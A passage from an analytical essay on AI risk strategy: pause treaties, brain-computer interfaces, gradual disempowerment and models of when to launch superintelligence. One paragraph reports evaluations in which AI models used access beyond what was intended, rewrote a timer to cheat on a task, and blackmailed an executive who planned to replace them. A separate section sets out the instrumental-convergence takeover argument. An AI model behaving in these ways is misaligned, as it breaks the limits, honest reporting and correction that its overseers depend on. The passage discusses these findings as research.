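A gain of 1 percentage point would still be valuable, since 1 per cent of the world's population is about 80 million people. But the table shows that the halt matters much more than earlier preparation. With a 5 per cent yearly chance of AGI, preparing ten years earlier raises the probability of being ready in time from 7.7 to 12.9 per cent. Reducing the yearly chance to 1 per cent raises the probability of reaching year 40 without AGI from 12.9 to 66.9 per cent, a gain about ten times as large.

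A treaty with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year can't protect humanity forever, though, and has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. Benson-Tilsen compares a pause to bailing out a leaking boat, which is pointless unless somebody also repairs the hull. He calculates that if humanity has only one lasting solution, finding it a year sooner is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer. Enhancement and ordinary alignment research are both possible solutions. Forty years would give alignment research several times as long as the field has existed.

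If enhanced people began work between 2046 and 2061 and needed another 10 to 20 years to solve alignment, the treaty would have to hold until some time between 2056 and 2081. A treaty can last that long, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. But a few states have built nuclear weapons outside it, and a single illegal superintelligence might be enough to defeat a ban on AI.

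Waiting has its own dangers. A participant in the LessWrong discussion argues that modern surveillance could make dictatorships permanent, so that more and more of the world would fall under them during a long pause. The reply is that the world has generally become more democratic, and that even an aligned AGI might put its owners in charge of everyone. Other background risks would also continue. At 1 in 20 per century, one of the rates considered earlier, they would add about a 2 per cent chance of extinction over 40 years. That is much smaller than the risk of building superintelligence now if it is anything like as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but if the danger is below 2 per cent, waiting would add more risk than it could remove.

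Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join a project to do this if one existed on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but he doubts that adult methods would be much faster without one. Geneticists can learn which genes affect intelligence by studying people already alive, but no comparable data exist for changes to adult brains. Researchers would have to try a method on a few volunteers, wait perhaps a year for them to develop new ways of thinking, then improve the method and repeat the trial. Animal tests could help show that a method was safe, but not that it made people more intelligent. For brain-computer interfaces, he expects that each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes could take several years of research, and that strong enhancement might need several such increases.

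## Connecting brains to machines to keep pace with AI

Some technologists think that linking brains to computers would let people keep control of AI after it becomes more intelligent than any human. Elon Musk co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016 partly for this reason. "It's mostly about the bandwidth," he told a conference in Dubai the next year, meaning the speed at which a brain can exchange information with a computer (ITPro, *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with AI to survive*). In a 2024 interview, he said that even a friendly AI would get bored waiting for people to finish a sentence, because for the AI it would be "like talking to a tree" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*).

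Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, made a related argument in 2017. Altman, in *The Merge*, calls a merger of humans and machines "probably our best-case scenario". He expects two species that both want to be dominant to come into conflict, and would rather have one team whose members care about each other. If there is no merger, he thinks humanity may turn out to be only the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, a start-up program that nobody needs once the machine is running. His merger might not involve surgery, since he says it could mean everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. (Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that merging would itself end the human species, which is a separate dispute.)

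Buterin supports part of this argument in his essay on defensive technology. He worries that even a stable balance between many superintelligent AIs would leave humans as "pets", and he sees brain-computer interfaces as a natural first step towards a better outcome. Musk comes closest to saying that merging with AI is necessary, while Altman calls it the best bet. Buterin says only that merging seems to him the most natural option for anyone who wants a future that is both superintelligent and human.

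The argument that Musk and Buterin share runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI will think and act much faster than people.
2. People will lose control of it because they are too slow to follow and direct it.
3. A fast enough link between brain and computer would remove the slowness.
4. Such a link would therefore keep people in control.

### From an electrode to a word

A brain-computer interface is a device that links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. Neurons signal to each other with electrical pulses, called spikes, that last about a thousandth of a second. An electrode thinner than a hair, pushed a millimetre or two into the surface of the brain, picks up the spikes of nearby neurons as tiny changes in voltage. A chip amplifies these changes and counts the spikes at each electrode many times a second.

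A program called a decoder then turns the counts into a command. To move a cursor, the simplest kind adds them up with different weights:

speed to the right = *w*₁ × *f*₁ + *w*₂ × *f*₂ + … + *b*.

Here *f*₁ is the rate of spikes at the first electrode, *w*₁ is its weight, and *b* is a constant. Another sum gives the vertical speed. To find the weights, researchers ask a paralysed person to imagine following a moving target with their hand, then choose the weights that best match the spikes to the target's movement. They have to adjust the weights from time to time because the signals drift.

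Decoding speech takes more steps. The person tries to speak, and several times a second a neural network estimates how likely they are to be attempting each of the 39 or so sounds of English. A language model then picks the most likely sequence of words. Some of the speed therefore comes from patterns of English in the language model rather than from the brain.

### What implants can do so far

*Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported*, in The Intrinsic Perspective, points out that researchers have let people control computer games with their minds for over 20 years. Few people have had brain-computer interfaces implanted, though. Michelle Patrick-Krueger and colleagues counted fewer than 70 trial participants up to 2023. Neuralink operated on its first volunteer in January 2024 and said two years later that 21 people had enrolled in its trials.

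Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. Many of the threads slipped out of the brain of the first volunteer, Noland Arbaugh, and Musk said in the 2024 interview that only 10 or 15 per cent of the electrodes were working. Arbaugh still reached 8 bits per second in a test of clicking on squares in a grid, according to the company. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct click conveys nearly 10 bits, so 8 bits per second would take about 49 clicks a minute. Neuralink's engineers managed about 10 bits per second with an ordinary mouse.

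Devices that need no surgery are much slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports 0.32 to 0.47 bits per second for one such headband, compared with 4.78 to 6.37 for a mouse.

The fastest communication has come from decoding attempted speech. The table converts the results to bits using the estimate in Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that English text carries about one bit per letter, because the preceding letters make each one easy to guess. The conversion ignores errors, so it overstates the performance of the less accurate systems.

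| Method | Speed | Errors | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined handwriting (Stanford, 2021) | 90 letters a minute | About 6% of letters before autocorrection | 1.5 |
| Attempted speech (Stanford, 2023) | 62 words a minute | 24% of words | 5.2 |
| Attempted speech (San Francisco, 2023) | 78 words a minute | 25% of words | 6.5 |
| Attempted speech (Davis, 2025) | 56 words a minute | About 1% of words in tests | 4.7 |
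| Expert typing | 120 words a minute | Not counted | 10 |
| Spoken presentation | 160 words a minute | Not counted | 13 |

The Davis result is the most impressive for a patient. It comes from a man with motor neurone disease who had used his 256 electrodes at home for thousands of hours.

Other companies have made different trade-offs. Synchron puts 16 electrodes in a blood vessel next to the brain, which avoids opening the skull but picks up much less detail. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film of 1,024 electrodes on the brain's surface, and in 2025 American regulators cleared it for up to 30 days of use. Paradromics, which received permission that year for a trial of long-term implants, has reported more than 200 bits per second in tests on sheep. Its researchers played sounds to the animals and worked out from their brain activity which sounds they had heard.

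Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, has announced much more than it has shown. OpenAI led an investment in it in January 2026, and *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), a hostile blog post, says this turned a prophecy into a business plan. Merge Labs says it wants to connect with neurons through molecules and ultrasound, without placing implants in brain tissue. Neuralink has also announced an implant for blind people and large-scale production. Musk said in 2024 that Neuralink's devices might reach a megabit per second in about five years, which is 125,000 times Arbaugh's result.

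All these companies are starting with medicine, which Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) describes as a stepping stone for Musk. The devices restore lost movement or speech, and nobody has shown that any of them makes a person more intelligent. The closest result may be from 2018, when Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded activity patterns from the memory centres of epilepsy patients and played them back through electrodes. The patients' recall in a picture test improved by about 35 per cent. But many people with epilepsy have memory problems, so the experiment is weak evidence about healthy brains.

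### Ten bits per second

Musk's argument assumes that people think faster than they can type. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, think that thought is slow too. They estimate that almost every kind of human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second.

They ask how many different things a person could do in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. An expert typist produces two five-letter words each second, or 10 bits at one bit per letter. Hitting a key slightly harder doesn't change the text, so it doesn't count. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and that choosing one of 1,000 possibilities takes about 10 bits.

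Slow fingers might limit typing speed, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfold speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. One record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, at nearly 18 bits per second, and another memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, at about 5 bits per second. None of them had to move their hands quickly while learning, yet their rates were close to the typist's.

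Some of Zheng and Meister's estimates are higher, at 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 30 to 50 for recognising objects and 39 for speech. The speech figure accounts for how well one syllable predicts the next but not for longer patterns, which is partly why it is three times the 13 bits in the table above. "About 10" therefore means somewhere between 5 and 50. Even 50 bits per second is far below the megabit Musk hopes for and the roughly one billion bits per second that the eyes take in.

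*Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential*, published by Paradromics, disputes the estimate. It counts 14 groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions, sampled 10 times a second, which gives 14 × log₂10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. But the calculation treats every position of every joint as a separate choice. When people walk, their joints move together in a pattern they don't consciously select, so most of the 465 bits aren't decisions. Paradromics also has an obvious commercial interest. Its better argument is that patients want to see the Grand Canyon, not just hear it described. This is a good reason to build fast implants for blind or paralysed people, but it has nothing to do with keeping up with AI. Even Matt Angle, who runs the company, accepts in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that perception and behaviour seem to stay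 below 50 bits per second.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). The rate for conscious tasks seems the right one for controlling AI, because a person who directs a machine has to decide what it should do.

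A harder objection is that every measurement so far has been of people using their natural bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is sceptical of the grander claims for implants but accepts that people might have a faster inner stream of plans and meanings that no experiment has yet measured. The speedcubing result counts against this but doesn't rule it out. Jiang also doubts that the inner stream could be thousands of times faster, because the brain evolved to control muscles. Mammals' brains differ several thousandfold in volume, yet their main rhythms run at similar speeds.

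Jiang also distinguishes what a computer can decode from what a person means to communicate. A word may be active in someone's brain because they are about to say it, have just read it or have decided not to say it. The user therefore has to confirm whether they mean to communicate it, which takes time. The sheep in the Paradromics experiment are an extreme case, since their brains yielded 200 bits per second although they were not trying to communicate anything.

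### What a faster link would change

A brain implant can't save more time than a person spends communicating. If someone takes 60 seconds to reach a decision and 10 seconds to type it, a perfect implant would remove the 10 seconds and make them about 17 per cent faster. If they took 10 seconds to decide and 60 to type, it would make them seven times as fast. But Buterin expects a superintelligent AI to think a thousand times faster than people, so it would finish the same 70 seconds of work in 0.07 seconds.

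Bostrom made much the same objection in *Superintelligence*. He pointed out that the eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, so the difficulty is making sense of the data. Speeding that up would mean upgrading the parts of the brain that interpret the data, which make up almost all of the brain. A device able to replace them would amount to an AGI. He also doubted that healthy people would accept the risk of infection and bleeding for benefits they could mostly get from a screen and a keyboard. He added that one person could not simply copy a thought to another, because each brain represents ideas in its own way.

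These objections are strong against interfaces as a route to superintelligence, but weaker against a more modest plan in which the machine does most of the thinking and the human sets its goals. Musk himself suggests this when he calls humans a possible "source of will", comparing it to the way the thinking part of the brain already serves simpler desires for food and sex. Ten bits per second is enough to choose among about 1,000 options every second, so a person wouldn't need a megabit per second to set a machine's goals.

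But a person who needs so few bits could also give the instructions by telephone, as Meister told Scientific American. Setting goals also isn't enough to keep control. An owner who tells an AI to run a company profitably still has to know whether it is breaking the law, and a faster link wouldn't help an owner who can't understand the AI's reasons. The problem in that case is the difference in intelligence between the owner and the AI, which the second step of Musk's argument leaves out.

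Supporters' best reply is that an interface could give an AI feedback that a telephone can't. Buterin expects that involving people at each step of a decision would leave an AI less room to do something they would hate. Jiang notes that a good implant could detect error signals and shifts of attention, sometimes before the person acts. An AI might then detect its user's unease about a plan and stop to ask before the user put it into words. It would in effect get much more human feedback for the same effort. Nobody has tested this on a difficult decision, and unease is only useful if the person understands enough to be uneasy about the right things. An AI that acted on predicted approval could also start treating its own predictions as permission.

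### Whether the human part would last

Altman's argument has a gap, because a merger between some humans and some machines wouldn't stop anyone from building an AI with no human in it. Two species could still compete to be dominant, and the merged one would have to be capable enough to keep up with the AI.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without a sudden takeover, a single breakthrough in AI, or any AI that wants to harm them. All three have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, consumers, voters and soldiers. A government that depends on taxing its citizens, for example, has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI did the work and generated the tax revenue, that reason would weaken, and each company or ministry that replaced people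 would put pressure on its rivals to do the same.

A brain implant wouldn't change those incentives unless the human part contributed something that buyers or governments valued. Chess shows how that contribution can shrink. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Programs have improved so much since then that a human partner now adds very little. If the same happened in business, a firm that waited for a person's approval would lose to one that didn't, however fast the person's implant was. Chess has a fixed goal, though, and people may remain useful for longer in work where someone has to decide what counts as success.

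*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is open to question, because millions of people losing their jobs might vote for restrictions on AI long before they lost the ability to enforce them.

Governments could also require human approval for important decisions, as many already do for the use of lethal force. The law would then protect the human role, and could do so even for people without implants. Interfaces might make such a law easier to follow. If human approval took two seconds instead of a minute, companies would gain less by skipping it. This is probably the strongest practical case for merging, but interfaces would then support regulation rather than replace it. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* goes further, saying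 it is hard to imagine people keeping their grasp on the world without a closer fusion with machines. That may be true, but difficulty imagining an alternative is weak evidence that none exists.

### An implant as an instrument of tyranny

Jack Rafferty argued in a 2020 essay on the EA Forum that brain-computer interfaces could make a permanent totalitarian government more likely. Past tyrannies could watch what people said and did, but people could still hate the regime in private and wait for a chance to act. A device that reads brain activity might reveal disloyalty before people acted on it. One that alters brain activity might punish disloyal thoughts, reward loyal ones or dull the feelings that lead people to rebel.

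Present technology is nowhere near this. Implants cover a small area of the brain, and researchers need the user's cooperation to train the software that decodes brain activity. In 2023, Jerry Tang and colleagues used a brain scanner to reconstruct the rough meaning of stories that people were hearing or imagining. Participants had each spent 16 hours in the scanner first, and they could defeat the decoder by thinking about something else, such as a list of animals. But the technology is improving. In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that people with paralysis only imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent accuracy.

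Implanting a whole population would also take an enormous number of operations, and a government could do most of its spying on citizens with phones, cameras and ordinary AI. But a dictator might need to implant only a few thousand generals, ministers and bodyguards. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian rulers removed by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings only 32. Implanting insiders could therefore protect a ruler from the most common danger, although the ruler would still have to trust whoever ran the decoder.

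If merging with AI succeeded, most of the population might get implants voluntarily, because they couldn't find good jobs without them. A future government would then inherit the equipment, much as it might inherit Bostrom's unused surveillance system. More capable implants would be both more useful and more dangerous, because a link that let people think together with an AI could also let someone else observe or influence their thinking.

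For this reason, Buterin wants security-minded open-source developers to lead the field instead of companies with secret designs. Kunz's team tested another safeguard, a decoder that stays off until the user imagines a chosen password. It recognised the password more than 98 per cent of the time. Such measures could protect people from hackers and intrusive employers, but a government that can force people to have an implant can also order its makers to leave out the password.

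## Whether advanced AI is needed, and when it would be worth its risk

Most advocates of brain implants, and many advocates of enhancement, want them as a way to cope with advanced AI. Good claimed in 1965 that humanity needs the AI itself, because only a much better thinker could protect it from the other dangers of the age. Judging that claim requires comparing the risk from those other dangers, which builds up with every year of waiting, with the risk from AI, which comes all at once.

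### Background risk and transition risk

In Bostrom's terms, background risk behaves mostly like a state risk, while transition risk is a step risk. *State vs. step risk*, a page on the EA Forum, points out that there is always some reason to end a state risk sooner. Postponing a transition, by contrast, doesn't in itself make it safer or more dangerous. The effect depends on whether people use the extra time to prepare.

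The same page says that most existential risk comes from transitions, since self-made dangers are much larger than natural ones. That inference seems hasty, because existing nuclear arsenals are self-made but pose a state risk, one that adds up for as long as they exist.

If the step to superintelligence went well, it might permanently reduce the risk from everything else. Good's claim therefore depends on how much protection superintelligence would add and whether anything less dangerous could provide it.

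### What AI could protect against

Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to counter new biological weapons, help governments avoid war and advise them on the consequences of very large decisions. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, covers much the same dangers but proposes more specialised software. It divides the most promising tools into three groups: those that help people foresee dangers, those that help them cooperate, and those that tackle a particular danger directly.

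The table lists some of these uses and adds one in the last row. The right-hand column is a rough judgement, because Forethought doesn't sort its tools by how capable the AI would need to be.

| Danger | How AI might help | What it would probably take |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | Screen orders for DNA and detect outbreaks early | Narrow tools |
| Theft of powerful AI models | Find and repair weaknesses in computer security | Narrow tools, or AI at about human level |
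| Mistakes about new technology | Forecast its effects and check claims | AI at about human level |
| War between great powers | Suggest agreements and verify that countries keep them | AI at about human level, and governments that trust it |
| Misaligned AI | Do alignment research | Something close to AGI |
| A weapon that no known defence can stop | Invent a new defence | Perhaps superintelligence |

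Screening DNA orders mostly means comparing them with sequences known to be dangerous, which takes no general intelligence. Verifying treaties is harder. Forethought suggests that AI systems could act as arms inspectors that don't leak secrets. Such an inspector might examine a laboratory and report only whether it had broken the rules, which could make countries more willing to accept inspections for biological weapons. But each government would have to believe that its rival hadn't tampered with the inspector. Using a more intelligent AI wouldn't remove the suspicion of tampering, and might increase it.

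The bottom two rows give the best reasons to want something more powerful. An AI able to do alignment research as well as leading scientists would already be close to AGI, so people would have to trust it before it had helped them solve alignment. As for the last row, Nielsen thinks there may be cheap methods of mass destruction that no other technology could stop. A superintelligence might find a defence that humans have missed, or it might find that none exists. People would then need inspectors and police to stop anyone from developing the weapon.

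Forethought argues that people can speed up the development of useful AI tools by collecting the right data, writing good tests and persuading AI companies to devote computing power to them. Getting a tool even a few months sooner could matter if a defence then arrived before the weapon it was meant to stop. One group can often do this work alone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually requires agreement with others. The tools also carry risks. Software that helps people coordinate could help a small group seize power, and software that makes threats more credible could start a race to extort concessions.

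*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) makes a more detailed case for stopping short of AGI, which it describes as a combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants to ban systems that have all three and build "Tool AI" that lacks at least one. An example is AlphaFold, which is extremely good at a single task, predicting the shapes of proteins. He notes that it used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of the language model GPT-4. He believes that tools like this could provide almost everything people want from AI. He accepts that cures for all diseases would take longer without AGI and calls the delay "a real cost".

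It may be hard to stay on the safe side of that line. Aguirre admits that improving one of the three properties tends to improve the others, and that developers might easily turn a very capable system that only answers questions into one that acts. An AI with expert knowledge of virology could also be dangerous even without autonomy or generality. But narrower tools could provide much of the protection. Humanity strictly needs superintelligence only if it faces a danger that people with such tools could neither prevent nor defend against, and nobody has shown that such a danger exists.

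### The argument that superintelligence would kill everyone

The argument for a high transition risk is fairly short:

1. A superintelligence could take control of the world's resources, including its people, if it tried.
2. Intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, and nobody yet knows how to give an AI the intended goals reliably.
3. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to interfere, so an AI with the wrong goals would probably seek both.
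4. People use resources and might switch the AI off or build a rival, so it would have a reason to kill them even if it felt no hostility.

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of his 2014 book posted on the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology website, includes versions of the first three steps. The third is called instrumental convergence because AIs with very different final goals would converge on the same means.

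The main objection is that a chain of plausible steps can still have an improbable conclusion. Quillette's *'Superintelligence,' Ten Years On* (2024) says "a lot has to go consistently and infallibly wrong". If each of the four steps has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 41 per cent chance, and at 50 per cent per step that falls to 6 per cent. But these figures are for a single superintelligence. If ten developers each built one with an independent 6 per cent chance of killing everyone, the total risk would be nearly 50 per cent, unless an early, well-aligned system stopped the others.

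Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objects for a more practical reason. He takes the danger from AI seriously, but his experience of training AI has made him sceptical of "clean-sounding stories" about how it must behave. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that Amodei should explain why his experience suggests the predictions are likely to fail in humanity's favour. That is a fair request, because AI that is hard to predict could turn out worse than expected as well as better.

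The fourth step is perhaps the least certain. Bostrom says it is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. It might leave some people alive because doing so would take few of its resources. The survivors' permanent loss of control could still be an existential catastrophe, as could the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but neither would be extinction.

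Tests of existing AI provide some evidence about the second and third steps. OpenAI's 2024 system card for its o1 models describes a hacking test in which the target computer failed to start. A configuration mistake gave the model access to the system running the test, and it used this access to start a new copy of the target that gave it the answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that recent models sometimes cheated on programming tasks. One model was supposed to make a program faster but rewrote the timer instead. That year, Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies were given access to a fictional firm's email and sometimes blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them.

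These results support the second step, since they show that developers couldn't reliably make the models behave as intended. The hacking test also looks like a mild case of the third, since the model took extra access that was useful for its task. But the blackmail happened in an invented setting, and none of the models was close to being able to take control of the world, so the results provide little evidence about the first and fourth steps, which an argument for extinction also needs. Researchers noticed the misbehaviour, but they might not notice it in a superintelligence, which Häggström thinks might hide its aims.

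### The best time to launch if only survival matters

Nobody knows how large the transition risk is, but a simple model shows how it should affect timing. Damon Binder published one in 2021. Suppose that the only aim is for humanity to survive, that background risk is a constant *b* a year, and that a successful superintelligence would end it. Safety research makes launching less dangerous over time, so the risk from AI falls from *P*₀ today to *P*₀e^(−*gt*) after *t* years. Humanity has to survive both the wait and the launch, and its chance of doing so is

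*S*(*t*) = e^(−*bt*) × (1 − *P*₀e^(−*gt*)).

Let *P* be the AI risk at a given moment. Waiting slightly longer brings a benefit of *g* × *P*, the rate at which AI risk is falling. It has a cost of *b* × (1 − *P*), because a background catastrophe makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded. Waiting is worthwhile while the benefit is larger, so the best time to launch is when the two are equal:

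*g* × *P* = *b* × (1 − *P*), which gives *P* = *b*/(*b* + *g*).

Suppose that AI risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, and that background risk is 0.1 per cent a year. Humanity should then launch advanced AI when AI risk has fallen to 0.001/0.051, or about 2 per cent, which takes about 46 years. This gives it about a 94 per cent chance of surviving both dangers. Launching immediately, 46 years too early, would reduce that chance to 80 per cent, whereas launching after 100 years, 54 years too late, would reduce it only to 90 per cent.

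The best time depends heavily on the background risk. The table keeps the same starting risk and rate of safety progress.

| Background risk | Launch when AI risk has fallen to | Years of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million a year (Ord's estimate for natural hazards) | 0.002% | 184 |
| 0.01% a year | 0.2% | 92 |
| 0.05% a year (about 1 in 20 a century) | 1% | 60 |
| 0.1% a year | 2% | 46 |
| 1% a year | 17% | 4 |

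Anything else that makes the world safer therefore strengthens the case for waiting. If vaccines, treaties and the tools that Forethought describes reduced background risk from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent a year, the best wait would double to 92 years.

Binder points out that, with a constant background risk, humanity should always launch the AI eventually, however dangerous it is. If safety research had stopped making progress, even a 99 per cent risk would be better than certain extinction. This is the necessity claim in mathematical form, and it assumes that nothing else can bring the background risk towards zero. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model, richer societies might do so by spending more on safety. In the earlier example, where a risk of one in six halved every century, humanity had a 70 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely. A superintelligence whose risk was stuck at 40 per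 cent would lower that chance.

The model also treats humanity as one decision-maker. Binder warns that a government afraid of being destroyed in a war would base its decision on its own risk, not humanity's. If it put that risk at 1 per cent a year, it would launch advanced AI once the AI risk fell to 17 per cent, even though humanity as a whole should wait until it fell to 2 per cent. Safety research could then backfire. If researchers published a method that cut the AI risk from 25 to 15 per cent, the government would launch when it would otherwise have waited.

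### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

Bostrom's 2026 paper favors developing advanced AI much sooner because it counts the life-years of people who already exist. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the untreated disease will be fatal. The patient might wait for a better surgeon, but not for too long.

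In his simplest case, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He takes the average person to have 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, he assumes that people would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds today, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

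(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below about 97 per cent.

Most of that tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. If life afterwards were also twice as good, it would be 67 per cent. These limits apply only if the choice is between building superintelligence now and never building it, and few people think humanity faces that choice.

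Bostrom therefore adds safety progress, as Binder does. Let *m*₀ be present mortality of 2.5 per cent a year, *m*₁ the mortality after a successful launch and *r* the rate at which AI risk falls. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when AI risk reaches

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

The table applies his formulas to an AI risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year. The second row adds a discount, so each year of life counts for 3 per cent less than the year before. The third keeps the discount and makes life after the launch twice as good.

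| What the calculation includes | Launch when AI risk has fallen to | Years of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 32% | 9 |
| A discount of 3% a year | 23% | 15 |
| The discount, and life twice as good | 37% | 6 |

Discounting favours waiting here because it shrinks the value of centuries of extra life, while the risk of dying soon remains nearly as bad. A better life after the launch favours launching sooner, but with the same discount and rate of progress, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching at a risk above 52 per cent, because waiting would still improve the chance of reaching it. Bostrom also allows for people valuing each extra year less as their lives get longer (few would toss a coin for either double their remaining life or immediate death), which makes the results somewhat more cautious.

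Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If a starting risk of 50 per cent fell by only 1 per cent a year, waiting would gain too little to justify a delay. If it halved every year, a wait of about four years would be enough. Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is very high and safety progress is moderate.

The rate of safety progress may also vary over time. Bostrom expects researchers to learn much more once they have an AGI to study, which could also help with the research. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and much slower progress after that. He sums up his conclusions as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to wait for months or a few years after building AGI before using it widely. In some, it is also best to reach AGI sooner than would otherwise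 happen.

A late pause would fail if the people in charge refused to wait once they had an AGI, when the commercial and military temptation would be greatest. Bostrom accepts that safety tests are useful only if decision-makers act on the results. In his model, the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its lead on safety work, but says any lead today is only a few months.

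Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. A pause that came too early might leave people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes. If computer chips and algorithms kept improving during it, AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended. A strictly enforced global ban might become permanent or lead to tyranny. These objections also apply to the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want in place while scientists enhance human intelligence. Bostrom says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

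### Why the two calculations disagree

Binder's background risk is the chance that humanity dies out. Bostrom's is mostly the chance that each individual dies. The difference is easy to see if ordinary mortality of 2.5 per cent a year replaces *b* in Binder's formula:

*P* = 0.025/(0.025 + 0.05), or about 33 per cent.

An AI risk of 20 per cent is already below this limit, so the best time to launch moves from 46 years away to now. This is only an illustration, because the formula tracks a single chance of survival and ignores how long people would live. But Bostrom's own formula gives almost the same limit, 32 per cent.

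The two calculations apply different standards, so neither corrects the other. If mortality stayed at 2.5 per cent a year, about two-thirds of the people alive today would die during a 46-year wait. That is an enormous loss by Bostrom's standard, but it makes no difference to the survival of the species, because other people would have been born. The 97 per cent figure doesn't support the claim that humanity needs superintelligence to survive, since nearly all the danger in that calculation comes from ordinary deaths.

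Bostrom's answer would also change if those deaths could be prevented without AGI. He says it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that age-related decline would soon fall by 90 per cent without it. Medical research, perhaps helped by Aguirre's narrower tools, could therefore remove much of the reason for haste.

### Trading extinction for wealth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. He supposes that advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in each year of use. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, around six times what the average person consumes in a year. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with further growth, so at some point they should stop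 using the AI.

The stopping point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, people should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer and carry a one in three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, at a rate that economists also commonly use, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent. In this second case, Jones's numbers imply that even infinite wealth would increase well-being by only a sixth and would justify a risk of at most one in seven. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, people should not use the AI at all in either case.

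Jones says he made up the yearly risks, so these results show what the answer depends on and are not estimates. His other main finding, which agrees with Bostrom's, is that people could reasonably accept much larger risks if AI also helped them live longer, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra wealth. He also calculates that even quite cautious people would accept about a 25 per cent risk if AI halved death rates.

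### Replies to Bostrom

Häggström finds it striking that Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to persuade people to care about future generations, now leaves them out of his analysis. Bostrom acknowledges this in the paper and says a later analysis will include them. Häggström thinks the omission lets Bostrom argue for haste while denying that he recommends it, and that a superintelligence might kill everyone before the later analysis appears.

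Häggström's second complaint is that even the people alive today want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves, since many also care about what happens after they die. He thinks most people would refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in 2030. He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble.

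Critics in an online discussion of the paper made similar points, and Bostrom answered some of them there. He said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance as a complete view of ethics, but that it might be part of a correct one and is worth studying separately. He also argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live centuries from now. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether any exist.

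That reply is persuasive, because even a moderate concern for humanity's future changes the result a great deal. Suppose someone values humanity's long-term future as much as *W* extra years of their own life, and thinks that humanity has a 90 per cent chance of that future without superintelligence and would be sure of it after a successful launch. In the choice between now and never, launching is better if

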